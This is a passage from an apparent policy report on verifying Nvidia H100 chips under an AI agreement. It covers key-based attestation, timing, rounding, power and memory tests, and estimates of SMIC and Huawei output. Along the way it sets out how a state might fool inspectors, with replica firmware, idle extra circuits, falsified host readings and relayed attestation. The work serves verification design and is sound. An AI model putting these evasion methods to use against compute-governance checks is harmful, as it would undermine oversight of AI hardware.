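The firmware must also suit the hardware. It writes values to particular registers (small storage locations that control the circuits), waits for fixed periods while circuits settle, and adjusts the connections to the memory. A die copied shape by shape on the original process should run it unchanged. If SMIC made the same logic on N+3, most of the digital circuits would still work with the firmware, but engineers would have redesigned the memory interfaces and high-speed links, so they would have to change the firmware that tunes these circuits, and probably the memory settings as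 well if the stacks came from CXMT.

Small hardware differences matter even among Nvidia chips of the same generation. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list one minimum firmware version for the H100 and H200 and different ones for the H800 and H20, two reduced versions that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

Adapting the firmware for a faithful copy would still be one of the easier parts of a replica project. The engineers would have working firmware to start from and genuine H100s for comparison, so a small team might need only months.

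### Writing firmware for a different design

A state that designed its own circuit couldn't use Nvidia's firmware, because the registers and control circuits would be different. It would have to write its own firmware, and the amount of work would depend on whose driver the inspector used.

If inspectors accepted a driver from the inspected state, writing the replica's firmware and driver would be a fairly ordinary task. Huawei already writes both for its own accelerators. The state could make its driver report the name "H100" and translate test programs into whatever instructions the chip used. Inspectors should therefore bring their own computer with an unmodified copy of Nvidia's software.

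To work with Nvidia's driver, the new firmware would have to respond to every command as an H100 does. Nvidia published the source code of part of its Linux driver in 2022, which shows many of the commands the driver sends. But Nvidia ships much of its software already compiled into the H100's native instructions, which are sparsely documented. The replica would have to either run these instructions directly or translate them during execution, which would be slower.

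Nouveau, a free driver for Nvidia's graphics chips, gives some idea of the effort reverse engineering takes. Volunteers began it in the mid-2000s and worked out much of the hardware's behaviour by watching Nvidia's own driver. The Linux kernel included Nouveau from 2010, but it usually ran programs much more slowly than Nvidia's driver. After Nvidia began requiring signed firmware for important functions in 2014, the volunteers could not run many newer chips at full clock speed.

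Unlike the volunteers, a state could pay hundreds of engineers and wouldn't need Nvidia's signature to run firmware on its own chip. AI coding agents would also speed up the work, because they can run the same test on a genuine H100 and on the replica, compare the results and correct the code many times a day. Even so, imitating a partly documented product closely enough to satisfy its original driver would probably take a large team years. This approach makes sense only for a state that can't reproduce Nvidia's circuit.

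### What attestation assumes

A valid reply shows that someone with access to a certified private key signed the inspector's challenge. To conclude that the device in the rack is a genuine H100, the inspector has to assume that nobody else has the key, that Nvidia certified only chips it made, and that the device in the rack produced the reply.

The key could leak before the chip reaches its owner. *ZTEE*, an article from the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, points out that anyone who generates a key outside the chip and then writes it in can keep a copy. It adds that as many as ten parties may handle a chip during packaging, testing and delivery. Nvidia says it destroys its copies, but an inspector can't verify this. Nvidia also says the key in its newer Blackwell chips is never exposed to software, firmware or the host computer, which protects it after manufacture but doesn't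 rule out an earlier copy.

A chip can avoid this risk by generating its own key. Flashbots discusses building in a source of random numbers, so that the chip could create its key after leaving the supply chain. Another option is a physical unclonable function, a circuit that derives a number from tiny accidental differences between chips. Even the original factory can't reproduce these differences on purpose. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes such circuits as a possible basis for chip identities that are hard to fake, but lists their security and effect on performance as open questions. Neither method can be added to the millions of H100s already in use.

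Nvidia's signing keys matter even more than the keys of individual chips, because anyone who obtained the key that signs device certificates could certify any number of replicas. The certificates that Lapsus$ stole from Nvidia in 2022 were for signing software and wouldn't help anyone certify a chip, but the theft shows that the company's signing material can be stolen. The inspector also has to trust Nvidia. That might be easy for American inspectors in China, but Chinese inspectors in the United States would have to rely on an American company to vouch for American chips. If the inspected state's own industry makes the chip, the state may control the manufacturer's keys, and attestation would then prove very little.

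Finally, the reply could come from a genuine H100 elsewhere if the replica can pass messages to it. Nvidia's design partly protects against this. Before attestation, the driver and the chip agree on a temporary key and use it to encrypt the data they exchange. If the inspector runs the test programs through the same encrypted connection, the genuine chip has to do the computing as well as sign the reply. The inspector would then know that a genuine chip was connected, but not where it was. Testing the machine on the inspector's own bench, with no outside connections, would rule out a chip elsewhere.

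This encrypted mode requires a recent Intel or AMD server processor with matching security features. It limits traffic between that processor and the H100 to about 4 gigabytes a second, so filling the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory takes about 20 seconds, but calculations inside the chip still run at full speed. Nvidia also turns off the performance counters, which record what the circuits are doing, because an attacker could use them to infer a customer's data. An inspector who wanted these readings would have to use a development mode that turns the counters back on.

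Even a valid report from the right device covers the device's firmware and settings, not its circuits, so a device with altered circuits and a valid key could return a perfect report.

### How far inspectors can trust the H100's protections

Nvidia developed these features for cloud computing, where a customer wants to keep data secret from the company that owns the machine. Its white papers promise protection against software attacks and "basic physical attacks", such as devices that listen in on the connections between components. The papers exclude sophisticated physical attacks, and the 2025 edition, by Nertney and Mandakolathur, keeps this exclusion. An inspected state would have the chips in its own buildings for years, along with well-equipped laboratories, so the excluded attacks matter most under an agreement.

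Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips could withstand such an opponent. Researchers with physical access have broken protections of this kind on commercial processors from several leading companies. Baker and colleagues also criticise how companies develop the chips. Security experts told them that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and that it would be safer to run security functions on an isolated part of the chip used for nothing else. Nvidia's accelerators instead run them on a processor that also performs other tasks.

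A hardware flaw would also be very expensive to fix, because software updates can repair some firmware but not the permanent boot code or the circuits. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, though they acknowledge that existing protections may be good enough.

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about identity. They rate the feasibility of chip identity verification as "High", meaning that they know of no major technological hurdles, and estimate that it would take one to three years to design and introduce. The estimate assumes political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their ratings. They also say it is unclear how well current chips would resist a determined opponent, so an agreement might need new or modified ones.

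They also rate secure cryptographic operations on the chip, such as signing, only "Medium", which means that some innovation is still necessary. That rating weakens the case further, because an identity based on a private key depends on these operations and can't be much more secure than they are.

The papers disagree partly because they consider different tasks. Baker and colleagues mainly discuss chips that would record and report all their own work, and they expect the worst problems with complex mechanisms. Signing a challenge is much simpler, and a small circuit that did nothing else would be easier to test and protect. Scher and Thiergart's estimate is plausible for a future chip with such a circuit. Neither paper settles the question for H100s already in data centres.

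Later work supports this view. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, argue that existing security components need rigorous testing because their designers had different opponents in mind. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says that the gap between commercial attestation and a version that could resist a state with physical access is "substantial but is narrowing".

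Ansari also argues that a treaty should aim for tamper-evident chips and doesn't need tamper-proof ones. A state might still extract a key from a tamper-evident chip, but an inspector could see that someone had interfered with it. This standard works against a state that wants to cheat without being caught. It is less effective against a swap, because the damaged chip would be at the hidden site and the inspector would examine only the replica. Seals and cameras would have to protect the genuine chips from the day the state declared them, before anyone could take them away.

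## Matching speed, power and arithmetic

An inspector can also test a chip without a key, by running programs on it and recording how long they take, how much power the chip uses and the exact digits the programs output. These measurements identify the chip's model but not the individual chip, because all genuine H100s of the same version should give much the same readings. A replica would have to match every reading the inspector chooses to take.

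Matching one speed figure isn't enough, because chips with similar peak speeds can have very different memory, caches and links. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) profiles the H800, the reduced version of the H100 for China. The H800 PCIe card has the same 114 multiprocessors and 50-megabyte shared cache as the H100 PCIe card, and its memory bandwidth is 2,039 gigabytes a second. An earlier paper, *Benchmarking and Dissecting the Nvidia Hopper GPU Architecture* (2024), reports reaching 91 per cent of the H800's theoretical bandwidth. Averaged over three Nvidia chips, fetching data from the shared cache took 6.5 times as long as from the small cache beside the arithmetic units, and fetching it from main memory took 1.9 times as long as from the shared cache.

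### Fast chips can imitate slow ones

To pass a timed test, a replica must be at least as fast as the genuine chip. It can also be faster, because it can lower its clock speed or add pauses to match. If a test requires as many operations as a genuine H100 can perform in a minute, a slower replica will finish late, whatever its firmware reports.

Timing is therefore a good check against shells and weak functional replicas, but a poor one against altered replicas with extra computing power. A chip with a fifth more multiprocessors than the declared model could leave the extra ones idle during every inspection and finish exactly on time.

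A state could speed up a slow replica by having it do less work. Strassen's method, published in 1969, multiplies two matrices with seven multiplications of half-size blocks instead of eight, which saves about an eighth of the work. Calculating with fewer digits would save more. Both shortcuts change how the results round, so an inspector who compared every digit with the right answer would notice. The inspector also has to choose the inputs at random on the day of the inspection, or the state could store the answers in advance.

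### A timed multiplication

Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns gives *n*² results, and each needs about *n* multiplications and *n* additions. For *n* = 8,192 the total is

2 × 8,192³ ≈ 1.1 × 10^12 operations.

*SGEMM-cube* (2025) lists the peak speed of the H100's SXM5 version as 989 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers, so the multiplication would take at least 1.11 milliseconds. Real chips fall short of their peak, partly because they lower their clock speeds to stay within a power limit. If a genuine H100 reached 75 per cent of its peak, the multiplication would take 1.48 milliseconds.

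A multiplication that takes 1.48 milliseconds is too short to time by hand, but the inspector can chain many of them by using each result, rounded back to 16 bits, as an input to the next. A chain of 40,000 would take 59 seconds, so an error of a fifth of a second with a stopwatch would change the measured time by only about 0.3 per cent.

Huawei's Ascend accelerators show how Chinese chips would perform. In *Ascend to Science*, Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran large 16-bit multiplications on the Ascend 910B and the newer 910C, averaging at least three runs after a warm-up. The 910B reached 259 trillion operations a second, 88 per cent of its peak. The 910C has two dies, and its measured speed of 324 trillion operations a second is 85.5 per cent of the peak for one die. The table assumes that both dies together would be twice as fast, which is generous because they would have to exchange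 data.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Time at peak (ms) | Likely speed | Likely time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, SXM5 | 989 | 1.11 | 742 (assuming 75%) | 1.48 |
| H100, PCIe | 756 | 1.45 | 567 (assuming 75%) | 1.94 |
| Ascend 910C, both dies | 758 | 1.45 | 648 | 1.70 |
| Ascend 910C, one die | 379 | 2.90 | 324 | 3.39 |
| Ascend 910B | 295 | 3.73 | 259 | 4.25 |

The 910B would fail by a wide margin. Huawei sells several versions of it, with published peaks of 295 trillion operations per second in *AscendFHE* (2026), 313 trillion in *AscSpMM* (2026) and 376 trillion in *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026). Even at the highest of these, one multiplication would take 2.9 milliseconds, about twice as long as on a genuine SXM5 module.

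The 910C is a much closer match. Its peak speed is almost identical to that of the PCIe H100, which it might well beat in practice. It would take only about 15 per cent longer than an SXM5 module to do the same work, and an inspector could mistake that gap for the effect of poor cooling. A 16-bit speed test alone would not be enough to tell the 910C from an H100, though anyone who took off the cooler would see its two dies.

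Other number formats distinguish the chips better. The H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8) as with 16-bit floating-point numbers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) lists 16-bit formats and 8-bit integers for the 910C but no dedicated FP8 support. The 910C would have to convert FP8 numbers to 16 bits, because they cover a far wider range than 8-bit integers, which can't simply replace them. The multiplication would then take the 910C at least 1.45 milliseconds, compared with 0.56 for an SXM5 module at peak and 0.73 for the PCIe card.

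The gap is even larger for ordinary integer addition. According to *AscendFHE*, the H100's PCIe version is about 2.6 times as fast as the 910B at 16-bit matrix multiplication but 5.6 times as fast at adding 32-bit integers. The H100 also has matrix units for 64-bit numbers. For a standard supercomputing benchmark, Xue and colleagues moved the steps that needed 64-bit precision to the host computer's processor.

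Newer Ascend chips are closing some of these gaps. In September 2025 Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 series would support FP8 at 1,000 trillion operations a second, about half the H100's rate. It plans for the Ascend 960, due in late 2027, to reach 2,000 trillion, matching the H100. If Huawei keeps to that plan, raw speed will stop being an obstacle about five years after the H100 came out, but the 960 would still differ from the H100 in almost every other measurement.

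### Memory delays and links

To measure memory delay, a program can follow a chain of addresses in which each value it reads gives the location of the next, so the chip can't start a read until it has finished the one before. If each read took 0.3 microseconds, a hundred million would take 30 seconds, long enough to time from outside. Repeating the test with longer chains also shows the size of the cache, because the average delay rises once the data no longer fit. On an H100 the delay rises at around 50 megabytes, while each die of the 910B and 910C has a 192-megabyte cache.

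A replica could switch off part of a cache that was too large and slow down memory that was too fast. It couldn't shorten a delay caused by longer wires or slower transistors, and it couldn't hide a missing memory stack from a program that filled all 80 gigabytes and timed how long they took to read back.

The links between chips need a separate test. To comply with American export rules, Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with the link bandwidth cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second and most of the 64-bit capability removed. The H800 otherwise multiplies matrices as fast as an H100, so a test of 16-bit multiplication can't tell the two apart, but timing a large transfer between chips can. Two replicas could use a private protocol with each other, so it would be better to link the suspect chip to a reference chip.

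### How matrix units round

Floating-point numbers consist of a limited number of digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. Every addition drops digits that don't fit, so the order of additions can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 16-bit numbers. The sum (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 equals 1, but 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) equals 0, because the format can't represent −65,503 and rounds it to −65,504.

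A matrix unit computes each result by adding many products. To save circuitry, it lines up several products at a time with the largest of them, drops everything beyond a fixed number of binary places, and adds what remains. Designers can choose how many products to add at once, how many places to keep, and whether to round or truncate the final total. No standard prescribes these choices, and manufacturers don't publish them.

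Suppose a program computes 1 − 1 + 2^−25, with all three terms in the same group of products. The exact answer is 2^−25, about 0.00000003. A unit that keeps 25 binary places returns this value, but one that keeps only 24 returns zero.

| Chip | Products added at once (16-bit inputs) | Binary places kept | Result of 1 − 1 + 2^−25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 4 | 23 | 0 |
| Nvidia A100 | 8 | 24 | 0 |
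| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 25 | 2^−25 |
| Nvidia B200 | 16 | 25 | 2^−25 |
| AMD MI300X | 8 | 24 | 0 |

These figures come from *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) and *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The H100, H200 and B200 behave identically with 16-bit inputs, so this test can identify the family of designs but not distinguish an H100 from the other two.

The H100 and B200 differ in their FP8 arithmetic. The H100's FP8 units keep only 13 binary places, and Xie and colleagues connect this low precision to problems that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in training its models. Nvidia raised this to 25 places in the B200. A convincing H100 replica would have to reproduce the low precision and also round FP8 calculations in two different ways. Khattak and Mikaitis found that one kind of FP8 instruction on the H100 uses the FP8 units, while another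 converts the numbers and uses the 16-bit units, which round differently.

Some quirks are even harder to guess. Nvidia's units don't normalize a product (rescale it to standard floating-point form) before adding it, so two products with the same value can give different sums. Khattak and Mikaitis added two tiny terms to 2.25 on a V100. The terms were kept when the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5 but lost when it came from 1 × 2.25. The A100 and H100 don't normalize their products either.

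### Measuring the rounding from outside

Three research groups have worked out these rules without seeing Nvidia's designs. Badash and colleagues multiplied carefully chosen matrices on Nvidia's chips and examined the results. To find the order of addition, they gave some of the products large values that cancelled out, then compared the result with the result when those products were zero. If the two matched in every bit, the chip must have added those products together before anything else. Other tests showed how many places the chips keep and how they round. The team then wrote a simulator that runs on an ordinary processor, and it matched the chips' output on all 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices that they tested.

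Xie and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested their simulator against ten Nvidia and AMD designs, using more than a million sets of random inputs for each matrix instruction. It matched every bit, apart from some codes that mark an invalid result. Khattak and Mikaitis tested eleven Nvidia chips with sets of up to ten million random inputs. Whenever a simulator and a chip disagreed, they looked for the cause, corrected the simulator and tested it again. The three groups agree on the H100's 16 products and 25 binary places, which is strong evidence because they used different programs and test inputs.

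These tests can't prove that a simulator is right in every case, because even sixteen pairs of 8-bit numbers have about 10^77 possible inputs. Khattak and Mikaitis learned of one odd behaviour, which affects only extremely small numbers, from a GitHub report that their model disagreed with a real chip. An earlier study had concluded that AMD's MI100 keeps three extra places, but *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) found that it adds its products exactly. A replica's designers could make similar mistakes, and an inspector with a good collection of unusual inputs might find them.

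Inspectors could also examine the output of a whole AI model. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) sent 256 requests to language models and trained a simple classifier on the exact probabilities the models returned. The classifier identified the right combination of chip, number format and software, out of 18, 83.9 per cent of the time, compared with 5.6 per cent for guessing. In another experiment, it distinguished the H100 from AMD's MI300X and Amazon's Inferentia with an average accuracy of 96.4 per cent.

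This method probably detects software as much as hardware. The classifier could tell Nvidia's A100 from its L40S every time in one 16-bit format, yet Khattak and Mikaitis found that the two chips round 16-bit products identically. The difference it detected may well come from Nvidia's libraries, which divide the work differently for each chip. A replica that Nvidia's driver accepted as an H100 would receive the H100's version of the program and might reproduce the pattern with no extra work by its makers. Zhang and colleagues also report that changing the number of requests processed together alters the pattern and that random noise can hide it, so direct tests of the matrix units are more reliable.

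### Can a new design reproduce the rounding at full speed?

An existing chip with different matrix units can't match both the H100's arithmetic and its speed. Khattak and colleagues conclude that no software setting can make different devices' matrix units give the same results. A chip could imitate the H100's rounding step by step in its general-purpose circuits, but those circuits are much slower than the matrix units. On the Ascend 910C, the general-purpose vector units perform 11.8 trillion operations a second per die, about 1/32 of the matrix units' peak. Each imitated multiplication would take several of those operations, so the replica would produce the right digits far too slowly.

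The designers of a new chip, by contrast, can build the H100's rounding into the matrix units from the start. Xie and colleagues recommend their simulator to chip designers who want results consistent with established products. The H100 cuts off digits, which takes less circuitry than rounding them correctly, and Nvidia presumably chose the method for that reason. A Chinese design that used it would lose no speed and might save some chip area.

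Huawei's present design is similar to the H100's in how many numbers it handles at once. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) describes Ascend's matrix unit as an array of elements that each take in 256 bits at a time. That is enough for sixteen 16-bit numbers, and the H100 adds sixteen products at once. This similarity doesn't establish how Ascend rounds, and the studies of rounding cover only Nvidia and AMD.

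Checking exact arithmetic can readily expose a different product with a false name, such as a relabelled Ascend. It would not expose a replica that copied Nvidia's circuit, because the copy would round correctly without any special effort. It also would not expose a replica whose designers had studied the published simulators and tested against genuine H100s. Those designers might still have made mistakes in rarer functions, such as those that approximate exponentials, which inspectors can also test.

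### Power and heat

An H100 that draws 700 watts and needs 1.48 milliseconds for the multiplication uses about one joule. Energy per multiplication reveals more than power alone, because a replica can stay within 700 watts by taking longer over the multiplication. A replica made by SMIC, whose transistors need more voltage for the same speed, might use 50% more energy than the H100.

The contents of the matrices can make an even bigger difference. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, ran the same multiplication on an A100 with different numbers and saw power vary by up to 67 per cent. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that matrices filled with one fixed value ran at 19.4 trillion operations a second, and random ones at 18.6 trillion, about 4 per cent slower. The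 circuits use energy mainly when bits change, and repeated values change few bits. Later tests, some on an H100, found power differences of nearly 40 per cent. A state that chose its own inputs could therefore make an inefficient replica look normal, so the inspector has to run identical matrices on the suspect chip and on genuine ones.

Heat is a useful second measurement because almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. In a water-cooled server, 700 watts warms water flowing at one litre a minute by about 10 degrees Celsius. If the water carried away much more heat than the metered electricity could produce, some of the power would be reaching the chip by another route.

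Power measurements might also expose fast replicas that timing tests miss. A chip with extra multiprocessors could do the H100's work at a lower clock speed and voltage, and so use less energy than a genuine chip. An inspector should therefore be suspicious of unusually high efficiency as well as low efficiency. But a careful designer could use up the saved energy on unneeded calculations, so that both time and power looked normal.

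An entire data centre's power draw is much harder to predict from theory. Baker and colleagues say that estimating how fully a given AI program should use a cluster, and what power reading should result, is an open research problem. Running a fixed test program on a single machine avoids most of the difficulty.

### Genuine chips that look suspicious

Chips of the same model can run at different speeds. Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, collected more than 18,800 hours of measurements at five large computing centres. Speeds varied by 8 per cent on average and by as much as 22 per cent, and the worst chips were up to 1.5 times slower than the median. The study came out before the H100 reached customers, but *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) reports that the variation grows as transistors shrink and is largest for programs that do the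 most calculation, which include matrix tests.

*ClusterBench* (2026) explains that small manufacturing differences change how fast a die can run and how much current it leaks. Power limits and uneven cooling then turn these into differences in speed. Repeating a test on the same chip doesn't help much, because slow chips stay slow, according to *PAL* (2024). Moving a suspect chip to another server would at least show whether cooling was the cause.

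The number of false alarms depends heavily on the inspector's cutoff. Suppose the speeds of 10,000 genuine chips follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 per cent. Flagging every chip more than 5 per cent below average would produce about 480 false alarms. A cutoff of 10 per cent would produce only about four, but it would also miss any replica that was 8 per cent too slow. Real chips would cause more false alarms, because Sinha and colleagues found outliers much slower than this curve would predict.

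Groups of chips are easier to judge than single ones. With the same standard deviation, the average speed of 100 genuine chips would vary by only about 0.3 per cent, so a batch of replicas that were all 5 per cent too slow would stand out. This works only if the inspector has measured genuine chips under similar cooling and the state hasn't scattered its replicas thinly among real ones.

The inspector could also reduce the variation by running every chip at a modest fixed clock speed, well below the power limit. The main tests in the A100 experiments on matrix values avoided that limit, and average running times agreed to within microseconds. But a slower replica could pass by running its clock faster than the inspector had ordered. It would have no spare clock speed to use in a full-speed test, so the inspector needs to test at full speed and accept some variation.

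### When the state controls the host computer

A chip gets its work and returns its results through a host computer. If the host belongs to the inspected state, the inspector can't trust anything the host's software merely reports.

| Measurement | Can the state falsify it through the host or the replica? |
|---|---|
| Clock speed, temperature or power, as the driver reports them | Yes |
| Running time on the host's clock or the chip's own counter | Yes |
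| Exact results with no time limit | Yes, by calculating them elsewhere |
| Exact results within a limit on the inspector's watch | Only with the help of other fast chips |
| Power on the inspector's own meter | Only by supplying power around the meter |

With the published simulators, anyone can now compute an H100's exact results on an ordinary processor, so the right digits no longer show that an H100 produced them. Timing now matters more, because an ordinary processor can't finish 40,000 large multiplications in a minute. The inspector needs the digits and the time from the same run, on inputs generated from a random number supplied at that moment.

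As with attestation, the inspector has to cut the machine's outside connections, because a genuine H100 elsewhere could run the whole chain and send back the short answer over even a very slow link. The same server may also hold seven other accelerators, and the inspector can keep them from helping by giving all eight a full load at once. If seven were genuine and the eighth was a shell, the server would take about a seventh longer than it should.

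## What SMIC's and Huawei's output shows about capacity

Huawei's Ascend accelerators are the best public evidence of what a state could build with its own chip factories. They do the same kind of work as the H100, and Huawei ships hundreds of thousands of them a year. But foreign factories made many of the parts, and Huawei has never had to make an Ascend look or behave like another company's product.

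### From the 910B to the 960

Huawei's main accelerator in 2024 was the 910B, which has one compute die of about 665 square millimetres. The 910C, its main product in 2025, joins two such dies in one package. The 950 series of 2026 also has two compute dies, but each is only about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank them to improve yield, because it expected to depend more on SMIC.

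The 950 comes in two versions with the same compute dies. The 950PR is meant for the stage in which a language model processes its prompt. That stage requires a lot of calculation but little memory bandwidth, so Huawei could use slower memory and begin mass production early in 2026. Huawei scheduled the 950DT, which has faster memory, for the end of the year.

Huawei published these dates in September 2025. Caixin Global's *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China* (2025) lists the 960 for late 2027 and the 970 for late 2028. A year later Huawei brought the 960 forward, with the 960DT now due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The new dates are three quarters and one quarter ahead of the original plan, according to 董's *华为全联接大会* (2026). Huawei also plans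 to release the 970 in 2028 and a 980 in 2029.

| Chip | Main production or planned launch | Compute dies | Maker of the dies | Peak FP8 speed (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | 2024 | One of about 665 mm² | TSMC and SMIC | No FP8 support |
| 910C | 2025 | Two of about 665 mm² | TSMC and SMIC | No FP8 support |
| 950PR, 950DT | 2026 | Two of about 400 mm² | Mainly SMIC (N+3) | 1,000 |
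| 960DT, 960PR | First and third quarters of 2027 | Not announced | Probably SMIC (N+3) | 2,000 |
| 970 | 2028 | Not announced | Probably SMIC (N+4) | 4,000 |

The speeds come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, and those for the 960 and 970 are Huawei's targets. The processes listed for the 950 and later chips are Epoch AI's expectations.

If Epoch AI is right about the processes, the earlier launch of the 960 is weak evidence of progress in manufacturing. Huawei would make the chip on the same process as the 950 and double its speed by using larger dies or putting more of them in a package, so it wouldn't have to wait for SMIC to develop a new process. The launch date also doesn't show how many chips Huawei will make. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that Huawei admitted at the same event that it couldn't keep up with demand.

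### TSMC's dies in Huawei's chips

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 agree closely. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecasts 805,000 accelerators, up from 507,000 in 2024. Epoch AI estimates 800,000, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gives 812,000. The three figures may not be independent, since analysts in this field often use each other's data.

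These totals don't show how many dies SMIC made, because Huawei also had a large stock of dies from TSMC. American export controls barred TSMC from making them for Huawei, but according to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers through an intermediary called Sophgo. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024, after analysts found a TSMC die in a Huawei accelerator. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

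Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. This roughly fits the $500 million, which would have bought 50,000 wafers at about $10,000 each. Huawei would then have got 58 working dies from each wafer. About 80 dies of this size fit on a wafer, so nearly three-quarters would have had to work, which is plausible for a process that TSMC had been running for years.

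The stock was big enough to supply every Ascend made in 2024 and 2025. The 507,000 accelerators made in 2024 had one die each if they were all 910Bs. Patel and colleagues expected 653,000 of the 2025 accelerators to be 910Cs, which have two dies each, and the other 152,000 had one. The two years' output therefore needed just under 2 million dies, or about 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed in assembly. SMIC did make some of the dies, but Huawei could have shipped the same number of accelerators without them.

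The Ascends shipped before 2026 are therefore good evidence that Huawei can design large accelerators and that Chinese companies can package them, but weak evidence that a Chinese factory can make large dies in quantity. A teardown of a 910C, cited by Epoch AI, found a processor made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea, so a laboratory could not have used that chip to judge how well Chinese factories make either part.

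The 950 is better evidence. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, of which 430,000 are 910Cs and 1.07 million are 950s. *The Wall Street Journal* also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. If SMIC makes all the dies for the 950s, it has to deliver more than 2 million working dies in a year.

This estimate is much higher than people expected in 2025. Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million accelerators in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. Half of Epoch AI's total consists of 950PRs, which don't need HBM.

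Huawei's figures don't show how many 950s exist. The company says it has delivered more than 1,000 supernodes, systems that link many accelerators. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) says these contain 910Cs, while 董 says they contain 950s. Huawei's standard 910C system has 384 accelerators, so a thousand would hold 384,000, well within Epoch AI's estimate of 910C production. The 950 system that Huawei exhibited in July has 1,024, so a thousand would have used almost all of the year's estimated production of 950s by September, before the 950DT was due. TechNode's version is more likely, unless most of the 950 systems are much smaller than the one exhibited.

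### How many wafers SMIC can process

SMIC doesn't publish its capacity for 7-nanometre-class chips, which include those made on its N+2 and N+3 processes, and outside estimates differ by more than a factor of two.

| Source | Wafers per month | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 45,000, rising to 60,000 and then 80,000 | SMIC in 2025, 2026 and 2027 |
| CSIS, an American think tank | 50,000 (a target) | SMIC at the end of 2025 |
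| Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper | Fewer than 20,000 | All of China in early 2026 |
| Nikkei | 100,000 (a target) | All of China in 2027 or early 2028 |

The CSIS figure comes from Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* and the Nikkei figures from TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Part of the gap may arise because Patel and colleagues estimate capacity, meaning what the installed machines could process, while Nikkei's sources describe output. TrendForce's *SMIC 1H25 Net Profit Rises 35.6%, 7nm Capacity Reportedly to Double* (2025) cites a Taiwanese newspaper report that SMIC would double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026. Doubling Nikkei's figure would give just under 40,000 by the end of that year, well short of 60,000. The calculations below use 20,000 and 60,000 as the low and high cases.

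Ascend production is too small to show which estimate is right. At a middling yield, the dies for 1.07 million 950s would take about 3,500 wafers a month, allowing for packages that fail in assembly. Under either estimate, SMIC could make that many wafers and still have most of its capacity left for phone processors and other customers.

### Yield on a large die

Manufacturing defects, such as dust particles and badly printed features, land more or less at random. If a wafer has on average *D* defects per square centimetre that are bad enough to ruin a circuit, a die with an area of *A* square centimetres will have *A* × *D* of them on average. The chance that it has none is

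yield = e^(−*A* × *D*).

Doubling a die's area therefore squares its yield. If 40 per cent of small dies work, only 16 per cent of dies twice as large will.

Epoch AI uses Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, which measures 137 square millimetres, to show how yield falls as dies get larger. If 70 per cent of these processors work, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work on the same process, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. CSIS put SMIC's 7-nanometre yield at 20 per cent and calculated that 50,000 wafers would provide 400,000 910Cs. Each 910C contains two dies, so this is 16 working dies per wafer out of about 80. For a 665-square-millimetre die, a 20 per cent yield implies 0.24 defects per square centimetre.

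The two results are close, but neither is a measurement. Epoch AI assumed the 70 per cent for its example, and CSIS's figure dates from before 2026 and probably describes an older process than N+3. SMIC has had time to improve since then, though N+3 has more steps that can go wrong. For SMIC, 0.2 is a reasonable middle case, 0.5 is pessimistic, and 0.1 is a good optimistic case because TSMC reached about that level with its 5-nanometre process in 2020.

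### What replicas would cost in wafers

Suppose each replica has two dies of about 500 square millimetres, because a single N+3 die would be too large. A standard wafer has the area of 141 such dies, but its round edge cuts off about 30, leaving 111 whole dies. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 37 per cent of these work, so each wafer yields 41, enough for about 20 replicas.

| Defects per cm² | Dies that work | Replicas per wafer | Wafers for 10,000 replicas | Wafers for a million replicas |
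|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 34 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 0.2 | 37% | 20 | 490 | 49,000 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 4.6 | 2,200 | 220,000 |

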